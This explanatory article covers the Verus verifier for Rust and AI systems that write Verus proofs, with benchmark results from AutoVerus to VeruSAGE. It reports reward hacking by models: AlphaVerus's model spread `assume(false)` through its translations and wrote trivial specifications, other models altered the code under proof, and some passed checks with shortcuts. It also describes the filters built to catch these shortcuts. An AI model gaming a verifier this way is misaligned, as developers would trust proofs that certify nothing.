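# Verus and AI-written proofs of correctness for Rust code

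## How Verus checks a Rust program (2023 to 2024)

Verus is an open-source tool that proves, before a program runs, that its Rust code does what its specification requires. A specification is a precise statement, written in an extended form of the Rust programming language, of what a function must do. The proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Computer scientists call this approach formal verification, and since 2024 they have used Verus to test how much of this work language models can do.

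Rust is a language for low-level software such as operating systems and databases. Its compiler enforces rules of ownership and borrowing. Each value has one owner at a time, which can lend it to any number of readers or to a single writer, but not both at once. These rules stop a program from using memory after freeing it, and they stop two threads from writing to the same place at the same time. They do not stop it from computing the wrong result. A function named `largest` that returns the smallest element still compiles. Programmers can also bypass these rules with the keyword `unsafe`, which they need for structures such as the doubly linked list, where two neighbours point at each node. In unsafe code, the programmer is responsible for memory safety.

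*Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2023) presented the tool at OOPSLA, a programming languages conference. A larger group then extended it to whole systems in a second paper with the same short title, *Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2024). The case studies in the second paper contained 6,100 lines of running code and 31,000 lines of proof, so people still had to write about five lines of proof for each line of code. Verus checked code 3 to 61 times faster than earlier tools did.

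### Three kinds of code

A Verus file mixes three kinds of code, which the 2023 paper calls modes. Executable code is the ordinary program. Specification code defines what the program should compute, in purely mathematical terms. Proof code contains the argument that the executable code meets that specification. Verus removes the specification and proof code, together called ghost code, before compilation, so it adds no run-time overhead.

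| | Specification | Proof | Executable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present in the compiled program | no | no | yes |
| Subject to Rust's ownership rules | no | yes | yes |
| Must terminate | yes | yes | no (2023 version) |
| Can have preconditions and postconditions | no | yes | yes |

One example in the 2023 paper computes Fibonacci numbers and uses all three modes. A specification function gives the textbook recursive definition over natural numbers of any size. An executable function computes the same number with a fast loop on 64-bit integers. Its precondition (`requires`), which must hold when the function is called, is that the answer fits in 64 bits. Its postcondition (`ensures`), which must hold when the function returns, is that the result matches the specification function. Proving that the loop never overflows depends on the fact that Fibonacci numbers never decrease. The automatic solver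 cannot do the induction needed to prove this unaided, so the programmer writes a lemma, which is a recursive proof function with this fact as its postcondition.

Such proof functions must terminate, because one that called itself forever could justify a claim by assuming that same claim. In 2023, Verus did not require executable code to terminate. Later versions also require programmers to show that loops end, although they can turn this requirement off, according to Verus' reference page *Attributes*.

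### From function to formula

The check begins with Rust's compiler. Lattuada and colleagues illustrate this with a function that moves money between two accounts. If a caller passes the same account as both source and destination, Rust's borrow checker rejects the program before Verus starts a proof. In Dafny, an older verification language, comparable code compiles but the proof fails, and the developer has to work out that the two names might refer to the same account.

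Verus then translates each function into a logical formula. A variable that changes becomes a series of constants, one for each value it takes. A borrowed reference becomes a plain value, since Rust guarantees that nothing can alter it during the borrow. Other verifiers often have to model the computer's memory and prove, for each write, which data stayed the same. Verus mostly avoids this, so its formulas are smaller.

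For a function with precondition P, body S and postcondition Q, the formula has the form

P ⇒ wp(S, Q)

where wp(S, Q), the weakest precondition, is the least that must hold before S runs for Q to hold afterwards. Verus passes the formula to Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that decides whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and the like can be satisfied. The query is for a counterexample: values that make P true and wp(S, Q) false. If Z3 answers `unsat`, no such values exist, and the function meets its specification on every permitted input.

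Verus repeats this for each function separately. When one function calls another, the proof can use only the called function's postcondition, not its body. The official Verus guide illustrates this with `octuple`, which multiplies a signed 8-bit integer by eight. Verus cannot prove that `octuple(10)` equals 80 until the programmer adds a postcondition stating that the result is eight times the input. The example also fails at first because Verus requires proof that arithmetic does not overflow, and the result fits in 8 bits only for inputs from −16 to 15.

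Verus returns either a count such as `1 verified, 0 errors` or a message that points to a line, for instance a failed precondition and the call that broke it. It can report an error even when the code is correct, because no algorithm can settle every formula that contains "for all" or "there exists". Z3 therefore relies on heuristics, and by default it gives up on a function after roughly two seconds. How a condition is phrased also matters. In Verus' *Example* chapter on binary search, the proof succeeds when the precondition compares every earlier element of a sorted vector with every later one. Comparing only neighbours describes the same vectors but makes the proof harder for Z3. Much of the work of using Verus is finding the proof annotations (added assertions, invariants and lemma calls) that Z3 needs to prove a true statement.

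### Ownership of proofs

The main novelty of the 2023 paper is that a Verus proof can hold ghost objects that obey Rust's ownership rules. In most verification languages, ghost code can copy anything freely, as specification code still can in Verus. A ghost object can serve as a permission to use memory. Verus offers a pointer type, `PPtr`, that can be used only with a matching ghost permission, which also records what the memory contains. Writing needs exclusive access to the permission, while reading needs only a borrowed one. Freeing the memory consumes the permission, so a later read through the same pointer is an ordinary Rust ownership error. Z3 checks the remaining conditions, such as whether the permission belongs to the pointer. This makes a doubly linked list manageable, because the list keeps one permission per node in its ghost code, however many pointers lead to that node.

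Threads benefit in the same way, since two threads cannot both own the permission to write to one location. In a queue that Lattuada and colleagues verified, the receiving thread gains permission to read a slot only when the queue's counters show a waiting message, and it gives the permission back after reading. The 2024 paper added VerusSync, a notation for writing the allowed steps of such a protocol and a property that every step preserves. Verus generates the ghost objects from that description.

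Safe Rust code stays memory-safe even when its logic is wrong. For example, an out-of-range vector index stops the program instead of reading stray memory. However, as Verus' *Memory safety is conditional on verification* explains, a Verus library can leave out that run-time check and rely on a precondition that the index is in range, so the code is safe only if the proof succeeds.

### An example: the largest element

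The function below returns the largest element of a non-empty vector.

```rust
fn largest(v: &Vec<u64>) -> (result: u64)
    requires
        v.len() > 0,
    ensures
        forall|k: int| 0 <= k < v.len() ==> v[k] <= result,
        exists|k: int| 0 <= k < v.len() && v[k] == result,
{
    let mut max = v[0];
    let mut i: usize = 1;
    while i < v.len()
        invariant
            1 <= i <= v.len(),
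            forall|k: int| 0 <= k < i ==> v[k] <= max,
            exists|k: int| 0 <= k < i && v[k] == max,
        decreases v.len() - i,
    {
        if v[i] > max {
            max = v[i];
        }
        i = i + 1;
    }
    max
}
```

The first postcondition requires that no element is larger than the result, and the second requires that the result occurs in the vector. Both are necessary. With only the first, a function that always returned the largest 64-bit number would pass. Together they allow exactly one answer. A Dafny version of the example, Debian's *maximum.dfy*, proves this in a lemma named `MaximumIsUnique`.

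The lines under `invariant` are loop invariants, which are statements that are true before the loop starts and after every pass. Here they repeat the two postconditions for the part of the vector the loop has already visited. For the vector [3, 9, 4], the values change as follows.

| Moment | `i` | `max` | Elements visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| After the first pass | 2 | 9 | 3, 9 |
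| After the second pass | 3 | 9 | 3, 9, 4 |

All three invariants hold in each row. Verus never performs this run, or any other. It proves three implications that cover vectors of every length. Write I(max, i) for the invariants taken together, and max′ for the larger of max and v[i]:

1. v.len() > 0 ⇒ I(v[0], 1)
2. I(max, i) and i < v.len() ⇒ I(max′, i + 1)
3. I(max, i) and i ≥ v.len() ⇒ both postconditions

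The third works because i equals the length once the loop has stopped, since the first invariant keeps i from exceeding the length. "Every element before i" therefore means every element. The `decreases` line shows that the loop ends, since the distance to the end of the vector shrinks on each pass.

Without the invariants, the code would run exactly as before, but the proof would fail. Verus' *Loops and invariants* explains that Verus checks a loop as if it were a separate function, and the code after it can use only what the invariants state, plus the fact that the loop condition is now false. With no invariants, Z3 can establish that `i` is at least 3 for the vector `[3, 9, 4]`, but nothing about `max`. It cannot rule out that `max` is 0, which would break both postconditions, so Verus reports an error even though the program is correct. Omitting just one invariant can also make the proof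 fail. Without the `exists` invariant, Z3 cannot rule out that `max` is 100. Without `1 <= i <= v.len()`, it cannot rule out that `i` has run past the end of the vector and that the matching element is there.

### What a success rests on

A clean report from Verus is a proof only if several other things are in order. Lattuada and colleagues name the first four in the 2024 paper:

- The specification has to express what people wanted, which no proof can establish.
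- Verus has to translate code into formulas correctly and remove ghost code without changing the program.
- Z3 has to be right when it answers `unsat`. It produces no proof that a second program could recheck.
- The Rust compiler has to turn the source into faithful machine code.
- Any code that the developers exempted from checking has to behave as its specification claims.

*VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) has since reduced the second item. It gives the first thorough mathematical proof that the permission types and much of the surrounding type system are sound, including with threads. The proof is checked by machine in the proof assistant Rocq, but it does not cover the translation into formulas or the removal of ghost code.

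The last item covers more than it seems to, because even `largest` depends on unchecked code. The expression `v[i]` calls a function in *vstd* (2026), Verus' standard library, and Verus accepts that function's specification without proof. Unchecked code can also call `largest`. If ordinary Rust code passes it an empty vector, Verus cannot enforce the precondition, and the program crashes at `v[0]`.

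Developers exempt code from checking with explicit commands. `assume(X)` tells the solver to accept X without proof. The Verus guide calls it the "evil twin" of `assert`, which makes the solver prove X, and shows that after `assume(false)` Verus accepts even 2 + 2 = 5. `admit()` has the same effect as `assume(false)`, so Verus accepts whatever remains to be proved at that point. Both commands are useful while a proof is being written. A programmer can assume a hard step, check whether the rest of the proof works, and prove that step later. A finished proof should contain neither command, and Saarland University's *Setting up Verus, documentation, and how to submit take-home exercises* forbids students from submitting work that contains either.

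The marking `external_body` also belongs in finished software. It makes Verus accept a function's specification and ignore its body, which developers need for printing, device access and calls into unverified libraries. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* describes a related directive, `assume_specification`, which attaches an unproved specification to an existing library function. The same page marks a correct Fibonacci loop `external_body` and notes that the check would fail without the marking, because the loop has no invariants. Readers cannot tell from Verus' output alone whether a project uses the marking to hide a missing proof, as in this example, or to record a deliberate boundary, as with a printing function.

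### Why researchers gave Verus to language models

Proof annotations take up most of the effort in a Verus project, and they are removed before the program runs. A model can therefore write them badly, at length or by trial and error without harming the software, as long as they pass the check and use none of the exemptions. Yang and co-authors (2024), who built an early proof-writing system called AutoVerus, chose Verus partly because its practical focus made real use likely. Verus uses Rust's syntax, and language models already wrote Rust well. It also returns a result within seconds, so a program can feed each error message back to the model without a human assessing the proof.

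Knowing Rust's syntax is not enough to write Verus proofs. In the case study *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, Crichton (2026), an experienced Rust programmer, points out that specifications and executable code are in effect different languages inside one file, and that "for all" statements can need special annotations to guide the solver. Ordinary Rust code contains no invariants or lemmas, so a model could not learn to write them from it. Real Verus proofs were also very scarce. Yang and co-authors found fewer than ten Verus projects on GitHub, compared with hundreds for older verification languages.

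## The first AI proof writers, on small programs (2024 to 2025)

Few Verus proofs were available to learn from, so researchers compensated in other ways. AutoVerus put advice from human experts into its prompts. AlphaVerus translated programs from Dafny and used the results as examples. SAFE and PSV-Verus trained models on machine-written proofs that Verus had accepted. All four worked on short programs, mostly single functions.

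### AutoVerus: expert advice in prompts

In *AutoVerus*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a system that takes a Rust function with its specification and adds the missing proof annotations. Their main tests in 2024 used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May of that year. Before designing the system, they interviewed several of the people who built Verus. These experts ran Verus on a draft proof, picked an error, edited the proof and ran Verus again. AutoVerus imitates this process in three phases.

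In the first phase, the model sees three small worked examples and drafts invariants for every loop. It writes five versions.

The second phase applies general tips. Four prompts in turn each look for one common mistake:

- facts about constant inputs that appear in the precondition but not in the invariants
- missing array lengths
- "for all" statements that cover the wrong range
- invariants that hold on only some passes of the loop

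In the third phase, AutoVerus uses Verus' error messages to repair the proof. It has about ten repair prompts, most of which contain expert advice on a single type of error, such as a possible overflow or a loop invariant that fails at the end of an iteration. It repairs type errors first, because Verus cannot check a file that does not compile, and then repairs overflows and out-of-range indexes. The phase lasts up to ten rounds, and if an annotation keeps failing, AutoVerus deletes it.

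Verus checks each proof quickly, so AutoVerus can generate many candidates and use Verus to choose between them. A companion program, Lynette, first rejects any candidate that changes the Rust code or the specification, or that contains `assume` or `admit`. In the main test, Lynette rejected 326 of the 2,637 candidates (12%). Some of these changes look harmless, such as when GPT-4 simplified the loop it was supposed to prove correct.

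AutoVerus then ranks the remaining first drafts by how many functions Verus could verify, counting each loop as a function, and breaks ties by the number of errors. It also tries to merge drafts. For one task, the best draft lacked the invariant that a number N is below 1,000, so Verus could not rule out an overflow. Another draft had that invariant but lacked one for the length of an array, so Verus could not rule out a bad index. The merged version had both and passed. Merging solved 14 tasks for which every individual draft was wrong. Houdini, an older algorithm, solved 16 more across the three phases by removing the annotations that Verus could not prove and keeping the rest.

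AutoVerus's repair phase could produce a whole lemma, as it did for a Fibonacci function much like the one in the 2023 Verus paper. While repairing an overflow error, GPT-4o itself wrote the lemma that Fibonacci numbers never decrease. Verus rejected the lemma's proof, and three more rounds of repair fixed it. The Verus tutorial contains a proof of the same lemma, but it is organised differently, and GPT-4o could not solve the task without AutoVerus.

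Yang and colleagues assembled Verus-Bench, a set of 150 proof tasks, to test the system. In each task, the system receives code and its specification and must write the missing proof. The programs average 19 lines of executable code. Most come from three existing collections, and the remaining 23 come from Verus tutorials and libraries. The team left out 88 programs that Verus could prove without any annotations.

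| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Proved by AutoVerus | Proved by GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (beginners' programming exercises) | 78 | 68 | 43 |
| Diffy (programs with loops over arrays) | 38 | 38 | 5 |
| CloverBench (textbook examples) | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Verus tutorials and libraries | 23 | 20 | 11 |
| Total | 150 | 137 (91%) | 67 (45%) |

AutoVerus had up to three tries at each task. The baseline in the last column called GPT-4o repeatedly for up to ten minutes per task, with one long prompt that included the answers to four of the tasks. AutoVerus needed an average of 8.8 model calls for each task it solved, and about half of those tasks took two calls or fewer. With a limit of 30 seconds per task, AutoVerus solved 81 tasks, while the baseline solved fewer than 40. The benchmark cost about $37 to run.

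AutoVerus found 78 of the proofs in its first drafts, 22 through refinement and 37 through repair. When Yang and colleagues replaced the specialised repair prompts with a single general one, AutoVerus solved only 17 of the 37 tasks that had needed repair. On a small random sample of 30 tasks, GPT-4o solved 14 alone and 26 inside AutoVerus. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, solved 18 with the expert guidance in AutoVerus, more than GPT-4o solved alone.

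Of the 13 tasks that AutoVerus failed, six required a proof that some sum or product could not overflow. Five depended on facts about the collections in Verus' standard library, which the model had not learned well. The other two had complicated logic. The benchmark is a limited test because some of the system's designers already knew some of the tasks, and no task had specifications as long and interdependent as those of an operating system. AutoVerus later proved only about 20% of tasks on code from real systems.

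### AlphaVerus: examples from translated programs

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, tackles the harder problem of writing both the code and the proof from only a specification. It uses Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, without retraining it. The system stores everything it learns about Verus in a growing collection of examples and adds a random few to each prompt.

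Aggarwal and colleagues started with 562 verified Dafny programs from the DafnyBench collection. Translating them into Verus is not mechanical, because the two languages have different features and Verus requires some proofs that Dafny does not, such as proof that arithmetic cannot overflow. AlphaVerus therefore works in rounds of three steps each.

The first step is to sample up to 256 translations of each program. Those that Verus accepts go straight to the last step, a filter. If Verus accepts none, the ones that compile go to a search procedure called Treefinement.

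Treefinement builds a tree in which each node is a complete program together with its error messages. The branches from a node are the model's attempts to repair that program. Working with complete programs matters because the cause of an error is often far from the line where Verus reports it. A score decides which programs get more repair attempts:

s = (verified − α · errors − β · warnings) / (verified + unverified)

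Here "verified" and "unverified" are numbers of functions, and α and β set the penalties for errors and warnings. A program with two verified functions and one unverified function that causes a single error scores (2 − α)/3. Programs with higher scores get more repair attempts, but those with lower scores still get some, in case repairs to the highest-scoring program fail. The search tries sequences of up to eight repairs.

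The filter is necessary because the model translates the specification as well as the code, and Verus cannot tell whether the new specification still means what the Dafny original meant. AlphaVerus applies three checks:

1. A text search rejects known shortcuts, which are changes that make Verus report success without proving what was asked. Examples are `assume(false)` and markings that exempt code from checking.
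2. The model compares the translation with the Dafny original several times. The system rejects the translation if enough of these comparisons find a mismatch in the specification or the algorithm.
3. The model tries to satisfy the new specification with a trivial program, such as one that always returns an empty array. If Verus accepts such a program, the specification is too weak and the system discards the translation.

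Translations that pass the checks become examples for the next round. The system also pairs each failed version from Treefinement with the final program as an example of a successful repair. Trivial programs that passed Verus serve as examples for the third check. After all the rounds, AlphaVerus had translated about 45% of the Dafny programs. It had progressed to harder material, from basic syntax to number theory and then to programs that modify arrays.

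Aggarwal and colleagues then tested the system on human-written specifications for two sets of Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. A task counted as solved if at least one of 256 attempts passed.

| | HumanEval (85 functions) | MBPP (78 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B with ordinary examples | 11.8% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o with ordinary examples | 27.1% | 35.9% |
| AlphaVerus without Treefinement | 27.1% | 59.1% |
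| AlphaVerus | 32.9% | 65.7% |

Most of the improvement over plain Llama came from the examples. They also helped other models, raising GPT-4o's score on HumanEval from 27.1% to 37.7%. Treefinement added about six percentage points on each set, and taking more samples without it barely raised the HumanEval score.

AlphaVerus also did well at the easier task of adding proofs to finished code, solving 75.7% of these tasks on MBPP, compared with 65.4% for AutoVerus running on a 70-billion-parameter model. This does not show which method is better, because AutoVerus with GPT-4o had solved 87% of the MBPP tasks in Verus-Bench.

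In a trial on 100 Dafny programs without the filter, the model at first used `assume(false)` in a single translation. Verus accepted it, so it became an example for the next round. Soon the model was putting `assume(false)` into every program, and the number of genuine translations stopped growing. Even with that command banned, the model wrote trivial specifications and used a rarer command that permits infinite loops. No one had trained it to cheat, but the system reused whatever passed as examples, and shortcuts were easier to copy than proofs.

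### Training on proofs that Verus has checked

Unlike putting examples in a prompt, training changes the model itself, but it needs thousands of proofs. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024) produced them with a method called SAFE, described in *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution*. They began with 45,395 small Python and Rust programs, and GPT-4o rewrote 21,398 of them in the subset of Rust that Verus supports. None of the programs had a specification, so models had to write the specifications as well as the proofs.

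SAFE tests each specification on known pairs of inputs and outputs. The specification must accept at least 80% of the correct pairs and reject at least 60% of those with randomly altered outputs. For example, if the function `largest` is given the vector [3, 9, 4], a specification that requires only that no element is larger than the result would reject 7 but accept 12. SAFE may keep such an incomplete specification because it serves as an exercise, and a complete one may be too hard for a model just starting to learn.

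GPT-4o then ran for a month to produce the first thousand or so proofs. Chen and colleagues trained a smaller model on these, used it to write more proofs, kept those that Verus accepted and trained again. Three rounds produced 9,706 verified programs. Whenever a correct proof followed a failed one, they also trained the model to turn the failed proof and its error message into the correct version.

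Their test set had 139 tasks from three of the four sources behind Verus-Bench. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with SAFE, solved 52.5% with one first attempt and one repair. Given two attempts, GPT-4o solved 14.4% with a basic prompt and 30.9% with a long prompt full of expert advice. The best result, 70.5%, came from a trained version of the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeekCoder, which had ten first attempts and up to a hundred repairs. The quality of the specifications made a large difference. When the team trained DeepSeekCoder only on proofs for unfiltered specifications, its success rate on a single attempt fell from 43.2% to 17.3%.

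SAFE still depended on GPT-4o to get started and on a fixed stock of programs. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) removed both limits with PSV-Verus, in which one model, the proposer, invents specifications and another, the solver, writes code and proofs for them. The solver has only 3 billion parameters and tries each specification ten times. Verus checks the answers, and the accepted ones become training data. PSV-Verus also uses the solver's success rate to label each specification as easy, medium, hard or impossible. The proposer receives a sample of labelled specifications and writes new ones at a requested difficulty, and the loop repeats.

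PSV-Verus, which started from specifications in AlphaVerus' translated programs, solved 25.3% of MBPP tasks and 16.2% of HumanEval tasks with one attempt at each. A model trained the same way but without new problems scored 11.0% on each benchmark. The proposer controlled difficulty only loosely, as the solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% of attempts at those meant to be hard. Verification mattered far more than control over difficulty. When Wilf and colleagues trained the solver on all its answers, right or wrong, its scores fell to 11.3% on MBPP and 7.8% on HumanEval, no better overall than training without new problems.

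### Verus compared with Dafny and Lean

These systems all wrote proofs for Verus, so their results do not show whether Verus is a good choice for AI-written proofs. The main alternatives are Dafny, which also relies on an SMT solver, and Lean, a proof assistant in which the author writes out the proof in much more detail and a small, trusted program checks it.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) compared Dafny, Verus and Lean on thousands of vericoding tasks, in which a model writes both code and proof from a formal specification. The success rates were 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean, counting a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, usually within five attempts each. The best single models scored much lower. All nine models date from September 2025 or earlier.

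The percentages don't compare the languages fairly because the tasks differed. Language models translated many of the specifications from one language to another, and some translations lost conditions. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations. Many of the weak specifications were in Verus. About a quarter of the Lean tasks used a notation so new that the nine models together solved only 7.6% of them, which put Lean at a disadvantage.

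*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these differences. Experts wrote specifications with the same meaning in all three languages for 77 classical algorithms, including sorting, balanced trees and shortest paths in graphs. The models could revise their answers after seeing error messages. Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, had 15 rounds of revision, and GPT-5.3 Codex, from early 2026, had eight.

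| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding benchmark, any of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Vericoding benchmark, best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| AlgoVeri, GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Dafny still led on the fairer test, but whether Verus or Lean scored higher depended on the model. Scores are lower because the algorithms are harder. Proving a red-black tree correct, for example, requires showing that an insertion keeps the whole tree balanced, not just the part it changes. All these models are now several releases old, so the gaps between languages are more informative than the scores.

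The AlgoVeri scores also exclude programs that passed the verifier but that another language model judged not to implement the requested algorithm. This check lowered Gemini's Dafny score from 55.8% to 40.3%, but its Verus score only from 26.0% to 24.7%. Some of the rejected programs used shortcuts. Others were correct but too simple, such as a union-find data structure without the step that makes it fast, which a verifier cannot reject if the specification describes only the result.

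Zhao and colleagues traced Gemini's errors through the rounds of revision. In Dafny, it fixed its syntax and type errors within the first few rounds and spent the rest on the proof. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that do not exist. In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted through all 15 rounds. The model had to follow both Rust's rules and Verus's, for instance by converting a machine integer to a mathematical one before using it in a proof. Scarce training data made this worse. But part of the gap between Verus and Dafny reflects the extra work of ruling out overflow, which Dafny proofs don't need because Dafny's integers have no upper limit.

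## Coding agents prove parts of real systems (late 2025 to 2026)

AutoVerus did well on short programs, but when some of its developers later collected tasks from operating systems, storage systems and other real software, it proved only 20% of them. In December 2025, *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) reported an 81% success rate on the same tasks with a newer model and far fewer instructions.

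### Tasks from eight verified systems

The tasks form a benchmark named VeruSAGE-Bench and come from eight open-source systems that people had already verified with Verus. These include the operating system Atmosphere, the page-table code of another kernel (NRKernel), a memory allocator, a key-value store, and Anvil, which controls clusters of computers running Kubernetes. In each of the 849 tasks, a model must prove one function or lemma. The team copied the function or lemma and everything it depends on into a single file, then deleted its proof. The lemmas that the human proof relied on stay in the file without their own proofs, so the model can use them but cannot see how they were proved.

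| Average per task | Verus-Bench (small programs) | VeruSAGE-Bench (real systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in the file | 32 | 947 |
| Lines of specification | 8 | 496 |
| Lines of proof | 10 | 50 |
| Lines of proof that are loop invariants | 8 | 1 |
| Loops | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| Lemmas used | 0.07 | 2.4 |

Proofs of small programs consist mostly of loop invariants, but system code has so few loops that it hardly needs them. Its proofs consist mainly of lemma calls, case splits, inductions and arguments about the state of a whole system. AutoVerus was therefore poorly suited to system code, because its prompts concentrate on loop invariants. The few loops that do occur can still need long invariants, and one in Atmosphere needs 149 lines of them. The amount of specification to read adds to the difficulty, with an average of 2,037 lines in each task from Anvil's controller.

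### A script against a short prompt

Yang and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model on these tasks. The first is a scripted system, also named VeruSAGE, which adds about 15,600 lines of Python to AutoVerus. At each step, a planning prompt gives the model Verus' errors and the record of earlier attempts, and the model chooses a technique such as induction, case analysis or a special solver for bit operations. The model then edits the proof using a separate prompt with advice on that technique. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026), which reused the system, counts 35 such repair actions and 15 specialised sub-agents.

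The script also decides which edits to keep. A good edit can add errors for a while, so the script can't always keep the version with the fewest. For instance, splitting one difficult claim into three cases may replace one error with three easier ones. After a case split, VeruSAGE accepts more errors as long as the original one is gone and no new ones appear elsewhere. It stops after 20 steps or 20 minutes.

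The second way was to use a general coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs tools in a loop. For most models this was GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. The agent could run Verus, read its standard library and run a cheat checker, which rejects shortcuts as Lynette did for AutoVerus. The prompt was a single paragraph, mostly a list of forbidden changes, with no advice on how to prove anything.

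| Model | Script: tasks proved | Script: cost and time per task | Coding agent: tasks proved | Coding agent: cost and time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 41% | $0.67, 12.8 min | 17% | $0.81, 3.3 min |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 55% | $0.52, 12.7 min | 50% | $1.30, 3.7 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 58% | $1.72, 7.1 min | 64% | $6.65, 9.2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 67% | $1.47, 6.9 min | 81% | $5.61, 7.2 min |

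The script helped the two OpenAI models because they were weaker at Verus syntax and stopped sooner. When o4-mini worked as a coding agent, 38% of its final proofs still contained syntax errors, compared with about 1% for the two Claude models. On the Anvil controller, one of its three hardest projects, o4-mini stopped after about two minutes and fewer than three Verus runs per task. The script supplied a tutorial, repaired syntax and prevented the model from stopping early.

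Sonnet 4.5 needed none of this, and the script slowed it down by making it fix one error at a time. On one function from the memory allocator, it took ten scripted steps to find the correct proof, which put it past the 20-minute limit. Without the script, it added 53 lines to the 52-line file in its first attempt and finished within three attempts and two and a half minutes. But the script cost about a quarter as much per task, so it remained a reasonable choice on a tight budget.

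Sonnet 4.5's proofs were wordy, adding a median of 24 lines, compared with 9 for the human experts' proofs. In one Atmosphere proof, 16 of the 17 lines were unnecessary, because Z3 could fill in everything after the first lemma call. The extra lines cost money to generate, and people have to maintain them.

### Unpublished code and unfinished proofs

Most of these systems were public before the models' release, so a model might have seen the human proofs in training. Atmosphere is the exception, because its code went online only in November 2025, after all four models were released. Sonnet 4.5 proved 83% of Atmosphere's 157 tasks, slightly more than its average over the whole benchmark, so memorised proofs cannot explain the high score.

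Atmosphere's developers had also left some proofs unfinished. Yang and colleagues found 25 functions with a specification but no complete proof, and Sonnet 4.5 proved 23 of them, at an average of $8.45 and 13.5 minutes per function. For 17 of the 25, the developers had written much of the proof but used `assume` for one or two facts they had not yet proved. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of these when given the partial proof, but only six when it started from scratch. The partial proofs included intermediate facts the developers had chosen, and choosing such facts seems to have been harder for the model than proving them.

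The same weakness appears in the tasks that Sonnet 4.5 failed. It proved only 37% of the tasks from the Anvil controller, where the human proofs often depend on an inductive invariant, a statement that holds at the start and, if it holds before a step, also holds after it. Suppose a counter starts at 0, each step adds 2, and the goal is to prove that the counter never equals 7. This is true, but knowing only that the current value isn't 7 doesn't prove that the next one isn't, because the current value could be 5. The proof needs the stronger statement that the counter is always even, which rules out 7 and remains true when a step adds 2. For a cluster controller, the stronger statement may combine many facts about messages and machines, and Sonnet 4.5 often failed to find it.

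Sonnet 4.5 had a different problem with NRKernel. To keep a large proof manageable, NRKernel's developers hid the definitions of some specification functions from other parts of the project and provided lemmas about them instead. A proof elsewhere might have access only to the facts that a page table is "valid" and that a certain operation keeps it valid, which are enough to complete the proof. Sonnet 4.5 tended to conclude that the proof was impossible without the hidden definition. A second run solved about 10% of the tasks that the model had failed in the three hardest projects, so chance explains only some of the failures.

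### Higher scores and lower costs

Later models soon solved most of the benchmark. Microsoft, whose researchers helped build VeruSAGE-Bench, maintains a public ranking of proof-writing systems, which it describes in *About the Leaderboard*. *SEVERUS* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) cites the ranking's result for Claude Opus 4.5, which proved 93.9% of the tasks at an average of $13.65 each. That is well over twice Sonnet 4.5's cost per task, and at this price proving all 849 tasks would cost more than $11,000.

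*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (February 2026) describes an attempt to get similar results from a small model. Its method, VeruSyn, produced 6.9 million short Rust programs with specifications and proofs that Verus accepted. A model trained on the data from SAFE wrote many of them from scratch. To cover more of Verus' features, experts wrote close to 1,000 examples based on the Verus tutorial, and the model generated thousands of variations on each. The researchers also collected 4,557 records of Sonnet 4.5 working as a coding agent, including its reasoning and corrections. They used all of this data to train Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

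The test used 560 tasks from VeruSAGE-Bench and left out the projects that had supplied training records. Each model could produce up to 100 first attempts and 500 repairs per task. The small model proved 49% of the tasks at $0.61 each, while Sonnet 4.5 proved 54% at $39.24. The difference in cost is partly due to the set-up, in which neither model worked as a coding agent. Sonnet 4.5 did work as an agent in the VeruSAGE experiments, where it proved about 83% of the tasks from the same projects for a little over $5 each. The small model cost about a ninth as much but proved far fewer tasks.

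The few thousand records of Sonnet's work mattered more for system code than the millions of programs did.

| Training data for the 32-billion-parameter model | Real systems (560 tasks) | Small programs (150 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 14% |
| 6.9 million programs | 20% | 84% |
| 4,557 records of Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 58% |
| Both | 49% | 83% |

The short programs taught the model to prove other short programs and, on their own, almost nothing about large ones.

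### Taking the lemmas away

Every task in VeruSAGE-Bench comes with the statements of the lemmas that the human proof used, which someone verifying a new system would not have. Yang and colleagues removed the lemmas from 34 tasks in two projects and found only a small effect: Sonnet 4.5 proved 20 tasks instead of 22. In November 2026, Silva and colleagues tested this much more thoroughly with SeVerus, a method that turns an already verified project into a series of progressively harder tasks.

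One of their examples is a function named `is_sorted`, which checks that a list of integers is in ascending order and contains no value more than twice. The code is simple, but the original proof uses 17 lemmas. One states that if three consecutive elements are equal, their value occurs at least three times. Another states that no value occurs more than twice in a sorted list without three consecutive equal elements. Both depend on a more basic lemma, which states that a value's count in two joined lists is the sum of its counts in each.

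SeVerus turns this proof into 24 levels. At each level, a lemma can be given with its proof, given as a statement the agent has to prove, or missing.

- At level 1, the agent has to prove a single lemma, and everything else is in place.
- At level 22, the two lemmas about repeated values have lost their proofs, and the counting lemma beneath them is gone.
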